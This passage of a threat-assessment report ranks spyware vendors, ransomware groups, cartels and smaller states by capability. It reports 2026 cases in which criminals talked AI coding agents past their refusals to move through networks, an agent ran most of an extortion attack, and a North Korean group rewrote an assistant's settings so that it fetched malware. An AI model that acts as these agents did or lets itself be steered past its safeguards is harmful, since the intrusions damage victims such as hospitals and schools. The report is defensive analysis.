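The ban could hurt NSO far more than the damages. In a filing quoted by the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre, NSO told the court that such an order could "force NSO out of business". NSO had every reason to exaggerate, since it was asking the judge not to issue the order. Hamilton refused to suspend the ban during the appeal, and NSO was still filing arguments in August 2026, as MLex's *NSO pushes to vacate fee award to WhatsApp in US spyware litigation* (2026) shows.

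NSO may not have obeyed the court order. In June 2026 Meta, which owns WhatsApp, asked the court to hold NSO in contempt. Meta said it had disrupted new attempts to trick WhatsApp users into opening malicious links. Help Net Security's *Meta claims NSO Group still targets WhatsApp users despite court order* (2026) notes that Meta disclosed few technical details and did not explain how it traced the attempts to NSO. The order also leaves open routes other than WhatsApp. Whoever infected the Serbian activist used iMessage at least six weeks after the judge issued the ban.

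Sanctions on Intellexa have had a similarly limited effect. The US Treasury imposed them in 2024, but Google reported in December 2025 that the company was still operating and that its customers had targeted several hundred accounts (Business and Human Rights Resource Centre, *Google warns that "several hundred accounts" have been allegedly targeted*, 2025). Feroz notes in *Das Geschäft mit dem Ausspähen* that the United States has since lifted sanctions on Intellexa managers.

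US investors took over NSO shortly before the October 2025 ruling, according to CTech, an Israeli business publication. Mediafax's *Cel puțin 14 persoane din Serbia, vizate de programe de spionaj* reports that NSO now wants to expand in the United States and is trying to get off the Commerce Department's list. American owners may make the company easier for US courts to reach, but they may also help it win back suppliers and customers. Meta argues that the restrictions should stay as long as NSO defies American courts.

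NSO says that it sells only to vetted government agencies, for investigating terrorism and serious crime, and that its customers choose the targets. This argument is serious because police sometimes have a lawful reason to read an encrypted phone, and hacking one suspect's phone under a court order harms other people less than weakening encryption for everyone. Some European governments want this power. Austria, for example, plans to let its authorities install spyware on phones, subject to a constitutional court ruling that Feroz expected in autumn 2026.

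Critics reply that selling to governments does not guarantee lawful use. Stelios Kouloglou, a Greek journalist, was a member of the European Parliament's inquiry into Pegasus when his iPhone was infected, at least three times in all. The Knight Institute's *WhatsApp v. NSO Group* (2026) sets out WhatsApp's claim that NSO helped deploy Pegasus as well as develop it, which would weaken the defence that customers alone are responsible. The Committee to Protect Journalists (CPJ, 2026) joined ten other organisations in asking the appeals court to protect encryption from the spyware.

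The critics have the stronger case on how customers behave. Even if the vendors were right, a phone maker would still have to protect all its users from the same flaw, and a lawful first sale does not stop a later buyer. Lawsuits and sanctions have made the business more expensive and less certain, but enough vendors remain that defenders still have to plan for them.

### Where vendors rank

NSO exceeds OC4's limits on people and money, but it spreads both over many products and customers. It also lacks a state's legal cover and ability to intercept communications. A government customer can supply these, so the vendor and customer together may be stronger than either alone. The ranks below are judgements about an attack on phones, based on evidence up to 2026.

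| Adversary | What it has | Working rank |
|---|---|---|
| A vendor that can build its own chains, such as NSO | Regular zero-days, expert staff, continuing upkeep | OC4 |
| A government using that vendor's product | The same exploits, with legal cover and perhaps interception | OC4 |
| A smaller vendor that depends on bought or shared chains | Strong exploits while the supply lasts, less ability to replace them | High OC3 |
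| Criminals with a second-hand kit | Old exploits that still work on neglected phones | OC3 at most |

Outside phones and browsers, even the strongest vendor is closer to OC3. It has shown no comparable ability to plant an employee at a power company or get past the locks on a hospital's server room, and its customers rarely pay for that kind of work.

An unrestricted model would probably change the third row most. NSO already has people who can find flaws and build exploits, so AI would mainly let them do more of this work. A smaller vendor that now depends on exploit chains built by others might be able to repair them and eventually build its own, which would move it up to OC4.

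## Assessing ransomware groups and drug cartels

Ransomware groups rarely need exploits as good as a spyware vendor's. The security company Sophos (2026) surveyed technology managers in 17 countries and found that 79% of ransomware attacks began with a compromised account. This is consistent with criminals' small share of the zero-days in Google's count. Drug cartels need exploits even less, because they can often pay or threaten someone who already has access. An assessor ranking either kind of group has to look mainly at its staff, its money and the access it can gain through payment or threats.

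### Developers and affiliates

Most large ransomware operations split the work between core developers and affiliates. The developers write the program that locks files and run the leak site, where the group publishes stolen data. The affiliates break into victims' networks and share each ransom with the developers. In 2024 US prosecutors charged Dmitry Khoroshev with creating LockBit, for years the busiest of these operations, and said he took 20% of each ransom while the affiliate kept 80%.

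An affiliate can skip the first step by buying access from a broker. Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Payments Decline 8% as Attacks Surge 50%* (2026) puts payments to these brokers at $14 million in 2025, less than 2% of what victims paid in ransoms that year.

Because of this division, a hospital attacked under a famous brand can't infer much about who is attacking it. Vali Cyber, another security company, reports that one affiliate of Aur0ra, a group active since April 2026, compromised more than 20 organisations in nine countries. Each victim faced a small team with good tools rather than the whole group. Only four of the victims later appeared on Aur0ra's leak site.

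Leaks have shown how big the core of a ransomware group can become. In February 2022, after the Conti group declared its support for Russia's invasion of Ukraine, someone published tens of thousands of its internal messages. *Conti Ransomware Group Diaries* (2022), by the journalist Brian Krebs, used them to show that the group's payroll varied between about 65 people and just over 100. Ordinary staff earned roughly $1,000 to $2,000 a month for a five-day week. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, estimated Conti's 2021 income at $180 million or more. Paying a hundred people $2,000 a month would have cost $2.4 million a year, leaving the group nearly all of its income to spend on other things.

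A second leak, in February 2025, exposed about 200,000 messages from Black Basta, a group with former Conti members. The security company Trellix concluded that Black Basta probably had two offices in Moscow. Elliptic and Corvus Insurance had traced at least $107 million in ransoms to the group by late 2023. Some members used ChatGPT for criminal versions of ordinary office tasks: writing formal letters in English, debugging code and rewriting malware in another programming language.

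In May 2025, an unknown hacker published the database behind LockBit's affiliate website. It held 75 user accounts, about 4,400 negotiation messages and nearly 60,000 Bitcoin addresses. The number of addresses is no guide to income, because an address may never have received a payment. US prosecutors estimate that LockBit collected at least $500 million between 2019 and 2024, of which Khoroshev received at least $100 million. One of his developers, Rostislav Panev, earned about $10,000 a month.

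### What the groups earn

Ransomware groups received about $820 million in 2025, according to Chainalysis figures reported in The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels*. Chainalysis expects that total to reach $900 million as it identifies more payments, so the reported 8% fall from 2024 is doubtful. The 8% comes from comparing an early figure for 2025 with a revised figure of $892 million for 2024. The first figure for 2024 was $813 million, so income was flat when the first figures for each year are compared.

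Claimed ransomware attacks rose by half, while the share of victims who paid fell to 28% and the median payment rose from $12,738 to $59,556. Total ransom payments are spread over as many as 85 groups, an average of less than $10 million per group. The groups differ widely, however. Qilin, Akira and CL0P accounted for nearly 30% of the victims that Securin (2026) analysed for 2025.

CL0P is the best example of what a successful group can buy. Coveware's *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026) describes a method CL0P has used five times. The group buys a zero-day in software that many companies use to store or transfer files, steals data from as many of them as possible before anyone notices, and demands money from each. The exploit for the first campaign, in 2021, reportedly sold for a few hundred thousand dollars. Coveware, which handles ransom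 cases for victims, estimates that about a quarter of the 100 or more victims paid, and that CL0P probably earned tens of millions. The company argues that such campaigns have since become less effective.

An OC3 operation could afford that price. A hospital that used the software was exposed without CL0P choosing it as a target.

### What AI did in the attacks of 2026

The Aur0ra case has the most direct evidence, because investigators obtained the attackers' instructions to their AI. In late August, Sophos, which calls the group GOLD OGRE, recovered records from Cursor, an AI coding assistant. *Ransomware gang talked AI agents into doing much of its dirty work* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the operators gave agents stolen logins, targets and goals. The agents mapped the networks, searched for passwords and moved from machine to machine with little further direction. In some networks they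 gained control of the system that manages every account, and three of those victims later appeared on the leak site.

People still broke in at the start and launched the ransomware at the end. The attackers used commercial models from Cursor itself, Anthropic, xAI and Moonshot, and got round their refusals. Sophos also has high confidence that the group used AI to test whether its tools could escape detection.

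Earlier records from the same group show less capable agents. Gambit Security studied attacks on ten victims between April and May, in which an affiliate used Claude Sonnet 4.5 through Cursor. Infosecurity Magazine's *Threat Actors Abuse Cursor Agent AI to Assist Ransomware Operations* (2026) reports that most of the agent's commands failed at the first attempt and that some tasks never succeeded. A Gambit researcher quoted in KultureGeek's *Des pirates ont utilisé Cursor pour accélérer des attaques au ransomware Aurora* still estimated that the tool made operations 30 to 50% faster. If that held for a whole operation, ten people could do the work of 13 to 15. That would put a full OC3 team only slightly above the top of its class, so it would not turn a typical affiliate into an OC4 adversary.

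All of these companies sell security products, so they have a commercial interest in alarming reports. The Aur0ra findings are still fairly solid. Reuters checked part of the data and identified six of the organisations, though it could not establish whether every intrusion ended in theft or encryption. Gambit and a third company, CloudSEK, apparently worked from the same exposed server, so their reports do not independently confirm each other.

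An affiliate of the ransomware group 3AM attacked a group of UK schools between 10 and 19 September 2026. *3AM Hits European Schools*, Baciu's reconstruction of the attack for the security company Bitdefender, infers the use of AI from the attacker's commands. When a command failed, the next version followed 40 to 101 seconds later, whether the attacker had changed one detail or rewritten everything, while moving on to a new task took minutes. Baciu reads this as a person choosing each step and a model handling the retries. Some commands also contained mistakes about the schools' backup software that are typical of a model that has not looked up the details.

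Baciu acknowledges that this reading has limits because Bitdefender never saw the attacker's machine. It does not know which model was involved, where it ran, or whether a person was copying text back and forth. A person with several prepared commands might also retry within a minute or so, but that would not explain the mistakes.

The attacker achieved ordinary results, reaching 50 machines and encrypting 37 of them (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026). How the attacker first got in remains unknown. The attack lasted nine days despite fast retries, but on the last day the attacker linked three separate parts of the schools' network and spread across them in about three hours. Baciu notes that new links of this kind are rare and easy to monitor, so an alert on the first one could have given the schools time to act.

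JadePuffer is the case with the strongest claim to autonomy. *JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026) presents it as the first documented extortion operation that a language model ran from start to finish. Sysdig, Clark's employer, captured more than 600 pieces of code, full of comments explaining the reason for each step. After one failed login, the agent diagnosed the cause and wrote a working 15-line fix within 31 seconds. It then encrypted 1,342 configuration records and deleted databases.

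"From start to finish" is too strong. Clark later clarified, according to ITPro's *'It’s a marker of where extortion tradecraft is heading'*, that a person had set up the infrastructure, found the first credentials and chosen the victim. The agent also exploited old weaknesses, some public since 2020 or 2021. Clark's mentions of a "jail" and "planted" text suggest that the agent entered through a decoy machine, which would explain why Sysdig's record is so complete.

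JadePuffer was also bad at extortion. The agent never saved the encryption key, so nobody could have decrypted the records even if the victim had paid. The payment address in the ransom note is a standard example from Bitcoin's documentation, and Sysdig cannot tell whether the attacker controlled it or the model had reproduced it. A criminal business depends on victims believing that payment will get their data back. For a hospital, though, such a failure is worse than competent crime, because the hospital could recover its data only from its own backups.

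n0n has made the largest claims on the least evidence. National Law Review describes it as a new group that attacks through independent AI agents and has listed 365 victims in three months, including two large card companies and a bank. The bank denies that it was a victim and blames a software bug for an outage that week. One of the card companies has confirmed that the incident did not compromise payment card data, which is not the same as denying a breach.

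A ransomware group's own list of victims is unreliable because the group has every reason to exaggerate. Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Attacks Hit Record Monthly High in November* (2026) reports that Comparitech, a consumer security website, recorded 1,122 claims by all ransomware groups in November 2026, and that victims had confirmed 74 of them by early December. The true number is higher than 74 by an unknown amount, because many victims stay silent.

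Factors other than AI could also explain n0n's rapid growth. Researchers at CyberXTron, cited in Infosecurity Magazine's *Emerging Ransomware Gang Uses Backup Destruction Threats*, found that the group gets in with passwords stolen by other criminals' malware, which requires little skill. NCC Group cautions, in Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Attacks Surge 23% in October Following Record Quarter* (2026), that new brands may include experienced affiliates from older ones. A hospital should take n0n seriously but should not treat its 365 claims as a measure of what agents can do.

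### Why "84% of attacks" proves little

In October 2026, CBS News publicised a much broader claim in *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds* (2026). The claim came from the *Ransomware Risk Report* (2026) by Semperis, a company that sells protection for login systems. Semperis surveyed 1,200 IT and security professionals whose organisations had suffered at least one successful attack.

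The 84% is the sum of two different figures. Respondents reported attacks that used AI in 40% of cases and attacks that exploited the victim's own AI systems in 44%. Attackers don't need AI to exploit a victim's AI systems, so at most the 40% shows what adversaries can do with AI. Adding the figures also assumes that no attack involved both.

Even the 40% rests on what victims believed, and they had little way of knowing whether attackers had used AI. Bitdefender had a detailed record of the attacker's commands in the 3AM case and still could not establish what model was behind them. Clubic's *En France, 1 attaque par ransomware sur 5 aurait exploité les systèmes* (2026) gives 1% for attackers' use of AI in France, compared with 40% across all nine countries. Criminals are unlikely to avoid AI only when they attack French companies, so respondents probably understood the question differently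 or guessed.

MIT Sloan, a business school, has already withdrawn a working paper with a similar figure, which attributed 80.83% of ransomware events to attackers using AI. TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* notes that executives of a security company helped write the paper, and Techzine's *Report on AI-driven ransomware gave misleading picture* reports that critics could not see how it determined whether an attack involved AI. Securin, by contrast, studied 7,061 victims from 2025 and found only a small number of campaigns in which AI was critical. Securin is also a vendor, and its data predate all four cases above, so its finding may already be out of date.

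### Whether ordinary controls still work

Sophos concluded from Aur0ra that existing controls are still effective: patching internet-facing devices, using phishing-resistant login checks, and monitoring alerts from software that detects intruders. But it added that successful defence "relies on a quick response". Sophos (2026) makes the same argument in a separate report on AI, where its technology chief says that "what has changed is the clock", while attackers still need a way in and still leave visible traces.

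The cases support this view, since none of the attackers needed the kind of exploit that a spyware vendor sells. JadePuffer used old flaws, n0n uses stolen passwords, and the 3AM attacker relied almost entirely on tools already in Windows.

But an organisation can have a control without applying it everywhere. In Sophos's survey, 97% of the victims whose attackers got in with stolen credentials had a second login step somewhere in the organisation. Attackers encrypted data in 56% of all cases, up from 50% a year earlier. Organisations with 100 to 250 employees stopped 34% of attacks before encryption or extortion, while those with 3,001 to 5,000 stopped 46%. Recovery was more encouraging, with 55% of victims recovering within a week.

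Some attacks avoid these controls by manipulating people. Coveware's *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026) warns senior partners at law firms that several groups are studying their online profiles and telephoning them. The groups persuade the partner to cause the breach, so they don't have to break through a firewall. Coveware forecasts that the campaign will affect most of the 100 largest US law firms, though it admits that it is using fear to get their attention.

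PwC's review of the 2021 Conti ransomware attack on Ireland's health service found that the first infection happened on 18 March and the ransomware ran eight weeks later, on 14 May, after staff had not acted effectively on warnings. The service's recovery depended partly on Conti's choice to hand over the decryption key without payment, and even with the key it took until September to restore almost all of its applications. A group with AI agents may take days instead of eight weeks, which leaves a hospital much less time to notice a warning and act, particularly if its own AI refuses to examine the evidence.

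Ross McKerchar, who heads information security at Sophos, expects open-weight models to give attackers a growing advantage in finding flaws. He thinks defenders cannot rely on patching alone to keep up.

### What cartels have

Drug cartels are much larger than any ransomware group, though nobody knows exactly how large. Rafael Prieto-Curiel, Gian Maria Campedelli and Alejandro Hope estimated in *Science* in 2023 that Mexico's cartels had between 160,000 and 185,000 members. They put the Jalisco cartel at about 18% of the total, or roughly 31,000 people, and the Sinaloa cartel at about 9%, or roughly 15,000. The US Drug Enforcement Administration told Congress in the same year that Sinaloa had more than 26,000 members and associates and Jalisco more than 18,800. The two estimates differ on which cartel is bigger, partly because they are based on different definitions of membership.

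Income is even harder to estimate. Patrick Radden Keefe compared estimates in a 2012 *New York Times Magazine* article. The US Justice Department estimated that Mexican and Colombian groups earned $18 billion to $39 billion a year from American drug sales, while RAND put the export revenue of all Mexican groups at only $6.6 billion. Keefe put Sinaloa's share at about $3 billion. These figures predate the fentanyl trade, but even the lowest would let a cartel outspend an OC5 operation.

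Drug cartels spend nearly all of their money and labour on moving drugs and holding territory. When they want technical skill, they usually hire a specialist or force one to work for them.

The best-documented example comes from a 2025 audit by the US Justice Department's Inspector General of how the FBI protects itself from surveillance. In 2018, a person connected to the Sinaloa cartel told an FBI agent that the cartel had hired a hacker. The hacker watched people going in and out of the US embassy in Mexico City and picked out an FBI official. He used the official's phone number to obtain call records and the phone's location. He also used the city's cameras to follow the official and identify the people the official met. The cartel used the information to intimidate and, in some cases, kill potential sources and witnesses.

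The account rests on what one informant told the FBI, and the public audit does not explain how the hacker reached the phone records or the cameras. He may have broken in, or he may have paid somebody at a phone company or in the police. Nothing in the account requires a flaw in the phone itself. Even if the phone maker had fixed every bug in its operating system, the official's contacts would have been no safer, because it did not control the phone network or the cameras.

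Cartels have also built their own infrastructure. In the late 2000s the Zetas, then one of Mexico's most violent cartels, ran a private radio network across much of the country, with relay antennas on hilltops and solar power in remote areas. Mexican troops dismantled part of it in 2011 and seized more than 160 antennas. The news site Animal Político counted more than 30 engineers and technicians whom criminals had kidnapped since 2008, and some of them may have been forced to work on such networks.

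Hired experts can also become a weakness. Joaquín Guzmán, a leader of the Sinaloa cartel, had a Colombian engineer, Christian Rodriguez, build him an encrypted phone system. The FBI recruited Rodriguez, who helped it listen to Guzmán's calls and later testified at his trial. If an AI model could replace such a specialist, the police would have one fewer person they might recruit as an informant.

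Cartels have adopted drones more widely than any other technology. Mexico's army counted five attacks with bomb-dropping drones in 2020, 233 in 2022 and 260 in the first eight months of 2023. The US Department of Homeland Security detected about 27,000 drones within 500 metres of the US border in the second half of 2024, most of them presumably watching patrols or carrying drugs. A power company facing such a group would have to consider the risk of explosives being dropped on a substation, which its security software would do nothing to prevent.

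### Bribery and coercion

In 2023, a New York jury found that Genaro García Luna, the minister in charge of Mexico's federal police from 2006 to 2012, had taken millions of dollars in bribes from the Sinaloa cartel. A group that can bribe someone this senior could probably also bribe a system administrator at a regional hospital.

Bribery and hacking also work well together. In a scheme Europol described in 2013, drug traffickers hired hackers to break into the container-tracking systems at the port of Antwerp, so that the traffickers could collect containers holding their cocaine before the rightful owners arrived. When the port companies found the malicious software and blocked it, the gang broke into offices and attached devices to the computers.

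Ransomware groups have begun to adopt the coercive part of this. Help Net Security's *Ransomware pressure now reaches employees' homes and families* (2026) reports that 37% of victims in the Semperis survey described threats against the family or friends of staff. Another 23% reported swatting, a false emergency call meant to send armed police to someone's home. These figures are also self-reported, but people can tell much more reliably whether somebody threatened their family than whether an attacker used AI.

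Coercion is a particular problem for a defender that depends on human approval, because the power company's engineer might approve a harmful change under threat. Requiring two people in different places to approve the most dangerous changes would help, but would cause more delay.

Documented use of AI by cartels is scarce, and none of the operations described here depended on it. The 2018 surveillance required access to records and cameras, and a person could do the rest. AI would be useful for the same job today because it could search months of call records and footage for many officials at once. This is a reasonable fear, but not yet an established practice. A model also would not help a cartel obtain the records if the cartel got them through a bribe.

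### What police action has achieved

The most ambitious police operation against a ransomware group targeted LockBit. In February 2024 Britain's National Crime Agency, the FBI and partners in other countries took over its systems, seized 34 servers, froze more than 200 cryptocurrency accounts and obtained over 1,000 decryption keys. They also used LockBit's leak site to publish information about the group. In May they named Khoroshev as its leader and imposed sanctions on him, which made it legally risky for many victims to pay.

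LockBit had a new leak site running within a week of the takedown, but the damage to its reputation lasted longer. The National Crime Agency said the group had 194 affiliates before the takedown and 69 active ones three months later. By the end of that year, LockBit was offering access to its tools for $777, a sign that it could no longer be selective about its partners.

LockBit has partly recovered in the two years since its takedown, which went about as well as the police could have hoped. Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware Q1 2026* (2026) counted 163 new LockBit victims in the first quarter of 2026, the fourth-highest total of any ransomware group. LockBit is still smaller than it was, with about 8% of all claims on leak sites that quarter, compared with 23% in 2023 by the count of Palo Alto Networks, another security company.

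The ransomware trade as a whole has grown. Check Point Research counted an average of 707 claimed victims a month in early 2026, compared with Comparitech's 1,122 for November, although the two companies count differently. When a group fails, its affiliates can join another or start their own, as many of Conti's people did after it broke up in 2022. But ransom income has stopped growing, which Chainalysis attributes partly to police action and partly to better incident response by victims.

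Arrests work best where governments cooperate, and many ransomware operators live in Russia. Black Basta's leader claimed in leaked messages that well-connected officials had helped him leave Armenia after his arrest there in 2024. If that is true, he had some of the legal cover that RAND associates with OC4, though nothing suggests that a state gave his group wiretaps or spies.

Cartels replace their losses on a much larger scale. Prieto-Curiel and colleagues calculated that cartels must recruit at least 350 people a week to replace members who are arrested or killed, and that they manage to do so. Guzmán has been serving a life sentence since 2019, and the Sinaloa cartel continued without him.

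### Where both kinds of group rank

Conti's headcount and income in 2021 looked like those of an OC4 group. But the FBI attributed more than 1,000 victims to its ransomware by January 2022, so it was devoting only a small part of its resources to each. A typical affiliate's operation today is between OC2 and OC3. A leading group that concentrates on one valuable target fully reaches OC3, and its budget can exceed that level.

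No single level of the scale describes cartels well. The six attacks on which RAND's scores for OC3 and OC4 differ most are more informative. The entries below are judgements based on the public record, and those for cartels apply where the cartel has people on the ground.

| Attack | Leading ransomware group | Large cartel on home territory |
|---|---|---|
| A ready supply of zero-days | No, though CL0P buys one per campaign | No public sign of it |
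| Finding less secure copies of data | Often, once inside a network | Through insiders |
| Eavesdropping and wiretaps | Unlikely | Yes, through officials or hired hackers |
| Getting past physical access controls | Rarely | Yes |
| Planting an employee | Little evidence | Likely |
| Leverage over the organisation | Stolen data and threats to staff | Bribes and violence |

A large cartel therefore ranks as OC4 in attacks that use people or physical access, and as OC2 in hacking, or possibly OC3 if it hires help. The threat also depends on distance, so a hospital in Sinaloa faces the full range of attacks in the table, while one in Manchester would mostly face whatever the cartel could buy online.

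In the near term, an unrestricted model would help ransomware groups more than cartels. Ransomware groups already have targets, stolen passwords and a way to collect money, but they mainly lack enough skilled people to work on every network they could enter. The hospital should therefore expect more OC3-quality attacks at once, rather than a single attacker of a higher class. A cartel would gain cheaper hacking without a specialist who might talk to the FBI, but its strongest methods would change little.

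## Assessing smaller states

Even a poor state has advantages over a crime group. It can order a phone company to hand over an official's phone records, which a cartel would have to bribe someone to see. Its hackers can work from territory where foreign police cannot arrest them, and its diplomats can help agents abroad with little risk of prosecution. It can also pick gifted children at school, train them for years and assign them to hacking whether or not they want to do it.

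A state can also wait longer than most ransomware affiliates for an attack to make money. North Korean hackers began sending malicious emails to Bangladesh's central bank about a year before February 2016, when they tried to steal $951 million from it and got away with $81 million.

States also pay less for each attack than the price of its parts suggests. RAND points out that a state can reuse tools and infrastructure it has already paid for, so one more attack costs it far less than building the capability did. A team that already has a $500,000 exploit may spend an afternoon using it against a hospital, even though that target alone may not justify anyone buying the exploit.

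Smaller states acquire hacking capacity in at least three ways. North Korea trains its own hackers, Gulf states buy skills and equipment abroad, and Iran combines state units with private contractors.

### North Korea builds its own force

RAND cites an allegation that North Korea spends $400 million to $800 million on cyber operations, or 10 to 20% of its military budget. South Korea's government estimated North Korea's cyber workforce at 8,400 people in 2024, up from 6,800 two years earlier. Outsiders cannot check either figure. If both are right, North Korea has enough money for 40 to 80 OC4 operations at once and enough people for about 80, though many of those people probably do less skilled work.

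North Korea's cyber force pays for itself through theft. CoinGeek's *Google*, a trade-press article on North Korean thefts, quotes Chainalysis's estimate that North Korean hackers stole $1.34 billion in cryptocurrency in 47 incidents in 2024. On 21 February 2025 they took about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit in a single theft, which the FBI attributed five days later to a North Korean group it calls TraderTraitor. Before the cost of laundering, the proceeds equalled two to four years of the alleged cyber budget.

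The Bybit theft matters to any defender that relies on human approval. Several people had to approve each transfer from the wallet that the thieves emptied. The thieves compromised a developer at Safe, the company whose software Bybit used to manage the wallet, and changed what that software did. Bybit's staff then approved what looked like a routine transfer, so the thieves did not need to threaten or bribe them. A power company's engineer could make the same mistake if an intruder controlled the screen that described each change, and a second engineer looking at the same screen would not help.

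Bybit borrowed from other firms to cover the loss and kept paying customers who withdrew their money. It survived only because it could raise $1.5 billion in a few days. A smaller exchange would probably have closed.

North Korea's other large source of income is the wages of thousands of IT workers who use false identities to get remote jobs at foreign companies. UN experts estimated in 2024 that these workers earned $250 million to $600 million a year. The workers need help inside the countries where they claim to live. In Arizona, Christina Chapman kept company laptops at her home so that the people using them appeared to be in the United States. Prosecutors said the scheme involved 309 American businesses and earned more than $17 million.

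Planting an employee is one of the six attacks that best separate OC3 from OC4, and North Korea routinely does something close to it by getting its workers hired at companies. Most of these workers want a salary and take whatever job they can get, which is easier than placing a spy in a chosen post. But they still have logins, which the state can later decide to use. Microsoft suspended 3,000 email accounts that such workers had created, which gives some idea of the scale.

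### How North Korean groups use AI

North Korean groups first used AI for the parts of an attack that involve deceiving people. IntelFusions' *North Korea's hackers have woven AI into daily operations* (2026) summarises a Microsoft study from 29 October that placed eight groups on a four-stage scale of AI adoption. Three were at the top stage, where AI is part of the whole operation, four were at the third, one was at the second, and none was at the first, where groups are only experimenting.

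Jade Sleet, Microsoft's name for TraderTraitor, is one of the three at the top. Between 8 and 12 June 2026 it posed as recruiters for an invented company, then for two more, each with its own websites and social media profiles. In August and September, another group, Onyx Sleet, produced over 100 documents to deceive particular targets, dozens of them within minutes.

In March, a Microsoft analyst described Jade Sleet as a bureaucratic organisation that probably lacked the freedom to start using AI immediately, according to The CyberWire's *The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast 3.11.26* (2026). He contrasted it with the IT workers, whose decentralised cells choose their own tools. Seven months later Microsoft ranked both at the same stage, which is a quick change for a group like Jade Sleet. An assessor should therefore not count on bureaucracy to slow a state's use of AI for long.

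The groups have started to use agents too. Microsoft's *AI as tradecraft* (March 2026) described attackers' early experiments with agents, which were limited by unreliability and not yet at scale. By late October, Microsoft had seen Onyx Sleet and a related group using ARTEX, an open-source agent built for testing networks. It had been watching this for only a few days when it published, so the finding shows how fast the groups try new tools but not what they achieve with them. Microsoft also judged that people still direct North Korean operations.

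AI has probably helped the weaker groups most. Help Net Security's *With AI's help, North Korean hackers stumbled into a near-undetectable attack* (2026) describes HexagonalRodent, a less skilled group that offers false jobs to individual cryptocurrency developers and hides malware in the skills test. The group used commercial AI tools to build company websites and write malware. Expel, the security company that discovered the operation, says the group used AI heavily. OpenAI says a few accounts made limited use of ChatGPT and that its safeguards redirected openly malicious requests. Both accounts may be right, because Expel could see the group using several companies' tools, while OpenAI could see only the use of its own.

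A solo developer with $400,000 in a software wallet is a much easier target than an exchange. AI makes it practical to attack many such people, who have no security team and may never have considered that a state might rob them.

Providers can block accounts, as Cursor did in HexagonalRodent's case, but only if the attacker uses their service. Another group, Kimsuky, appears to be preparing to operate without such services. Business Standard's *North Korean hacking group builds AI tools to automate cyberattacks* reports that the South Korean security company Genians found software for running AI models locally on machines linked to the group. Reuters could not verify this. Microsoft's study is a reason for caution, because the only group it placed at the second stage was Emerald Sleet, its name for Kimsuky. Both findings could be true if Kimsuky has hardly used the tools it installed, or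 uses them where Microsoft cannot see.

In November 2026, Google described the latest case, a set of attacks on cryptocurrency organisations in North America and Europe. Google calls the suspected North Korean group behind them MIDNIGHT NEPTUNE (Reddy, 2026, *North Korean hackers using AI coding assistant to spread malware*). The group used false recruiters and imitation video-call services, and probably used language models to write some of its code. It also changed the settings of an AI coding assistant so that the assistant fetched the group's malware the next time somebody used it. A defender who gives an AI assistant access to its systems therefore has to protect the assistant's settings as well.

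In the same update, Google described a server with an AI system set up to search software for flaws, write exploits and launch them without human direction. It was the first such system Google had identified. EconoTimes' *Suspected North Korean Group Turned Claude Code Settings Into Malware Route* (2026) reports that Google did not link this separate discovery to North Korea, and that it had seen the settings but had not confirmed that the system worked.

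Microsoft mostly advises employers to vet the people they hire, by phoning references, checking whether candidates share phone numbers, and being suspicious of anyone who never appears on camera. The camera check is already weak. In 2024 KnowBe4, an American company that trains staff to recognise such tricks, hired a North Korean after four video interviews. It caught him when his new laptop began loading malware. Deepfakes may weaken the check further, though there is little evidence of this. In one theft, a victim reported seeing a fake video of a company's chief executive, but Google's investigators could not recover any files to confirm that it was made with AI.

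### What Gulf states buy

The United Arab Emirates had money but few trained hackers of its own, so it hired foreign ones. In 2019 Reuters revealed Project Raven, an Emirati hacking unit that employed more than a dozen former US intelligence operatives. They worked first through an American contractor and from 2016 through DarkMatter, an Emirati company. The unit pursued militants, but it also hacked rival governments, journalists and human rights activists.

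In 2016 and 2017 Project Raven used Karma, an iPhone hacking tool that the UAE had bought abroad, against hundreds of people, including the Emir of Qatar. *MIT Technology Review* later identified an American company that had sold an exploit that Karma used for $1.3 million. The price exceeds the budget of an OC3 operation but is small for an oil state. By the end of 2017 Apple's updates had made Karma far less useful.

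A state that buys its capacity can therefore rise several classes within a few years and fall back when a supplier leaves or a flaw disappears. Commercial spyware has since made buying capacity simpler because the vendor maintains the product. Hired staff are also a risk to their employer. One of Project Raven's American analysts became uneasy when she found the unit was targeting other Americans, and later described the operation to Reuters.

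More recently, Gulf states have been buying computing power for AI. In May 2025 the UAE and the United States announced a data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi that would eventually draw five gigawatts of power. That November the US Commerce Department allowed G42, the Emirati company building it, and Humain, a Saudi company, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips each. These projects are mainly commercial, and there is no public evidence that either government uses them for hacking. But Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al-Nahyan, who chairs G42, is also the UAE's national security adviser, so the company is closely linked to the country's intelligence services.

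### Iran's units and contractors

Iran's hackers work for the Revolutionary Guard, the intelligence ministry, or private companies that take contracts from them. The companies give the state extra staff and some deniability. In 2016 US prosecutors charged seven employees of two such companies with attacks that disrupted the websites of 46 financial institutions. One of them also got into the control system of a small dam near New York. He could have operated the dam's gate if the owner had not disconnected it for maintenance.

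Contractors also work for themselves. In 2024 the FBI and other US agencies described an Iranian group that broke into organisations, apparently for the government, and separately sold access to ransomware affiliates for a share of the ransom. The government had probably not approved these sales. A hospital that found this group in its network could not easily tell whether the group was there to spy or to make money, and might rank the same intruder differently depending on the answer.

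Iran will also carry out destructive attacks for no financial gain. In 2012 attackers whom US officials linked to Iran wiped about 30,000 computers at Saudi Aramco, the state oil company. In 2023 a group linked to the Revolutionary Guard took over industrial controllers at several US water utilities. Some still used the maker's default password, and defenders could have prevented those takeovers without any AI by changing it.

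The evidence on Iran's use of AI is older and thinner than that on North Korea's. In 2024 OpenAI found that accounts linked to the group behind the water attacks had been used to ask ChatGPT about industrial controllers, and judged that the answers added little to what public tools offered. In 2025 an Iranian group asked Google's Gemini for help with a script and pasted in the address of the group's control server and an encryption key. Google used both to disrupt the operation.

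Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (February 2026) reported that attackers were becoming more productive in researching targets, deceiving them and developing malware. Its Iranian example was APT42, a group that used Gemini to find email addresses and invent convincing reasons for approaching people. North Korean groups were doing similar things at the time. The lack of a later public example may only mean that Iranian groups have moved to models that no American company can monitor.

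### Hulio's case for state-owned AI

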